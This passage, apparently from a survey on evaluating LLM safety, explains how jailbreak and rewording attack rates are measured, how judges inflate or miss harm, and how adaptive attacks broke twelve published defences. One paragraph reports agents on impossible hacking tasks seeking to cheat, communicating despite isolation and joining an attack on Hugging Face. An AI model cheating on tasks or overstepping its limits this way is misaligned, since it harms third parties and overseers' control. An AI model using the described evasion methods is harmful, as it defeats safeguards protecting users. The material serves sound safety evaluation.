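Paraphrasing might undo a synonym attack more easily than an attack of this kind if the synonym attack depends on one unusual word, because the paraphrase may replace that word with a common one. Simplifying political claims had a similar effect on Bethany and colleagues' attack on fact-checkers. Character noise would probably be less effective against a synonym attack, because an ordinary synonym doesn't rely on a fragile string of characters.

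Paraphrasing can also hide a harmful request from a later safety check by making it sound milder. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a defence that reconstructs the user's request and has a language model audit both versions. The model blocks the request if the original clearly asks for harmful help, or if the reconstruction noticeably softens or conceals a harmful aim.

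## 2025–2026: What an attack rate shows about safety

If a chat model complies with a reworded harmful request, that one case proves the model has a weakness, provided the new wording still asks for the same thing and the reply really is harmful. If an attack finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the attack may have missed a wording that works. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks only as an "existence proof", without trying to measure a rate.

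Published research usually reports an attack success rate. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluate attacks by success rate alone.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 randomly chosen prompts and gets no harmful replies. If each prompt has a probability $p$ of producing one, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on $p$:

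$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. With no failures in $n$ prompts, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to safety benchmarks. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

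A clean result can be strong evidence about common failures. On Kaur's figures, if the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 clean replies shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A single harmful reply among the 520 proves that the model can fail, but still suggests that it rarely does. It favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five harmful replies. For rarer failures, with a rate of either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

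These calculations assume independent trials, but different wordings of one request often get the same response. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, they contain less information than 300 separate requests. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of wordings per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

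### When the attacker keeps trying

The 1% limit applies to one prompt chosen at random, but an attacker can try many. If 0.5% of wordings succeed, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 22% chance of finding none that work, while an attacker who tries 1,000 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. An attacker who uses earlier replies to choose each new prompt may need far fewer tries.

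*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee for a safety filter, but states that the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can send repeated queries. The certificates for synonym substitution are stronger in this respect because they cover every text in the declared set, however the attacker chooses it.

Kaur would count a whole TextFooler search as one trial because each replacement depends on the model's earlier outputs. A tester therefore can't solve the problem by counting each query of an adaptive search as a separate trial.

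The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how often the attack breaks unsafe models and how often it breaks acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

We learn even less from a weak attack. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases that Carlini and colleagues knew to be solvable. If its success rate were the same elsewhere, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a solution existed should lower that estimate to about 47% after a failed search. Kaur recommends measuring this success rate on a model known to have the weakness, but says that almost no laboratories report it.

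### False successes

A long search also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of its harmless replies. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-f)^K$$

| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
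| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If the judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, an attack that makes 100 tries per request would appear to succeed on about 63% of requests against a perfectly safe model. The figure would be lower if the model kept giving the same refusal, because the judge would probably keep giving the same verdict. It could be higher if the attack used the judge's scores to guide its search, since it might find safe replies that the judge misclassifies.

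Some judges make far more mistakes than this. In Gao's comparison with human labels, HarmBench's judge caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Its overall accuracy was 90.1%, so it must have flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. At that rate, ten independent tries would produce a false success on more than 80% of requests, though plain refusals are probably easier to judge than many of the replies in Gao's set.

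*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined replies from four open models under five attacks, including a direct request. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes to the text. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

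Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset in which half of the replies were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. This result applies to hard cases, because the selection had removed most of the obvious refusals. But those cases matter for an attack success rate, which counts only the replies that a judge flags.

Judges can also miss real harm. Gao used three small chat models as judges, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies that the judges had caught changed their verdict on 39% to 88% of those replies.

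A model that stops refusing does not always give a harmful reply. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), word substitutions in harmful prompts removed between 8% and 20% of refusals from five Qwen3.5 models, but the share of replies judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 percentage points. Counting every lost refusal as a successful attack would have greatly overstated the danger. Some of the substitutions may have made the requests milder.

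### Checking the judge

The most direct remedy is for people to read a sample of the replies without knowing the judge's verdict. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. One person labelled 185 replies, and their labels for unsafe replies agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But human readers make mistakes too. In Gao's study, a refusal sentence at the start of a harmful reply twice misled a trained annotator.

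A second judge can catch some of the first judge's errors. Zhou and colleagues used Claude as their main judge and had GPT-4o score 250 of the same replies. The two agreed on 95.2%, but most of the replies were safe, which makes high agreement likely. They disagreed on 12 replies. One judge flagged 21 and the other 19, so both flagged only 14 of the 26 replies that at least one had flagged.

Judges can also make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of ten was harmful.

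Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. A reported rate of 40% and a precision of 83.5% would give 33%. But precision depends on how common harmful replies are. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate $R$, with one reply per request, as

$$R = ta + f(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the true success rate, $t$ is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and $f$ is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. For HarmBench's judge in Gao's test, $t$ is 0.974 and $f$ is about 0.16. If an attack's true success rate is 5%, the measured rate will be about 20%. Solving the equation for $a$ recovers the 5%, while multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision gives 17%.

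The values of $t$ and $f$ can differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail on half of all requests and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet its labels give an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. A fair comparison therefore needs human labels for each system and each attack.

### How much the search adds

Even when every success is real, the attack's choice of words may not have caused it. A tester can check by trying two simpler methods with the same number of queries: sending the original text repeatedly, and replacing words with random synonyms under the same constraints.

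Suppose that, with 50 queries per request, repeating the request succeeds on 20 of 100 requests, random synonyms on 35, and the full attack on 42. Those 42 failures are a real problem for the model, but the attack's search adds only seven to the 35 from random synonyms.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating a prompt can be very effective. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, with about 50 attempts each, and the best succeeded on 88% of its 160 prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts unchanged, 50 times each, at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83%. They used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks succeeded on less than 60%.

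Some of those prompts were also harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A low success rate can also mean that the attack didn't suit the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page that a model will read. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

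| Type of defence | Number tested | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% success against each |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% success against one, over 90% against the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% success against one, and the other gave almost no protection |

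Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates don't show which defence is best. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is still very large. Attacks on one of the trained models had a reported success rate of 2% when the set of attacks was fixed and 96% when they were adaptive. Knowing how one of the secret checks worked raised the attacker's success rate against it from 76% to 95%.

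Strong automated attacks also missed weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together beat the defence every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The defences may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not measure how much extra work each defence created for them. They acknowledge that filters can still block unsophisticated attacks. But a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The same caution applies to S-GBT and RTD-Guard, two defences against word substitution whose developers reported no adaptive attacks.

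### Refusals under ordinary rewording

Zhou and colleagues measured how much refusals vary with ordinary rewording. They reworded each of 370 harmful requests as a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They sent the same texts to five models at temperature 0. They also reworded 250 harmless requests in the same ways.

| Model | Unsafe reply to the original wording | Unsafe reply to at least one of five wordings | Harmless requests refused only when reworded |
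|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No wording was the most dangerous for every model, and the average unsafe rate stayed between 8% and 13% for all five. The requests that models failed on changed with the wording, so the averages hid much of the variation.

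Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to two of the models, and no verdict on any request changed. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in failures, but they acknowledge that this test doesn't rule out judge errors that depend on the wording. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies independently, four extra wordings would add at most 4 percentage points of false failures. The measured increase was 5 to 13 points.

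Some rewordings also changed the request. The judge rated 82% of the indirect questions and 92% to 94% of the other versions as keeping the harmful intent. Excluding the rewordings that lost it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%. All five models are at least a year old, so current models may behave differently.

The effect of rewording varies between models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a small test that reworded an introduction presenting the user as a lawyer. Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one wording and 12 with the other. Apertus, another open model, refused 34 with the original and 57 with the paraphrase.

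### Failures that need no hostile wording

Attack rates and rewording tests both measure robustness to changes in the input. A model can also cause harm when nobody has disguised a request.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

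A synonym test would not have revealed this problem, because the model had not refused a request that the test could reword. A model could refuse every harmful request in every wording and still behave this way during a long task.

### Comparing versions of a model

Word-level tests can still catch regressions, faults that appear when a developer updates a model. The developer can prepare a set of reworded texts once, have people check that each keeps the original meaning, and send the same texts to every new version. Zhou and colleagues' set has only 1,850 prompts, and none of them depends on the model under test.

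Using the same prompts also makes small changes easier to detect. Kaur calculates that if the two sets of results are independent, a tester would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the same prompts, the tester can look only at those where the two versions give different results. If the results for six of 370 prompts change from safe to unsafe and none change the other way, the probability of such a one-sided split by chance is about 3%.

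The tester also has to keep the judge, the temperature and the maximum reply length the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes that choices outside the attacks can affect a benchmark's results.

If a new version of a model fails more often on a fixed set of texts, that is a good reason to investigate it. A drop in failures is harder to interpret because the developer may have trained the model on those texts or very similar ones. Testing the model on new rewordings of the same requests can show whether the improvement extends beyond the set.
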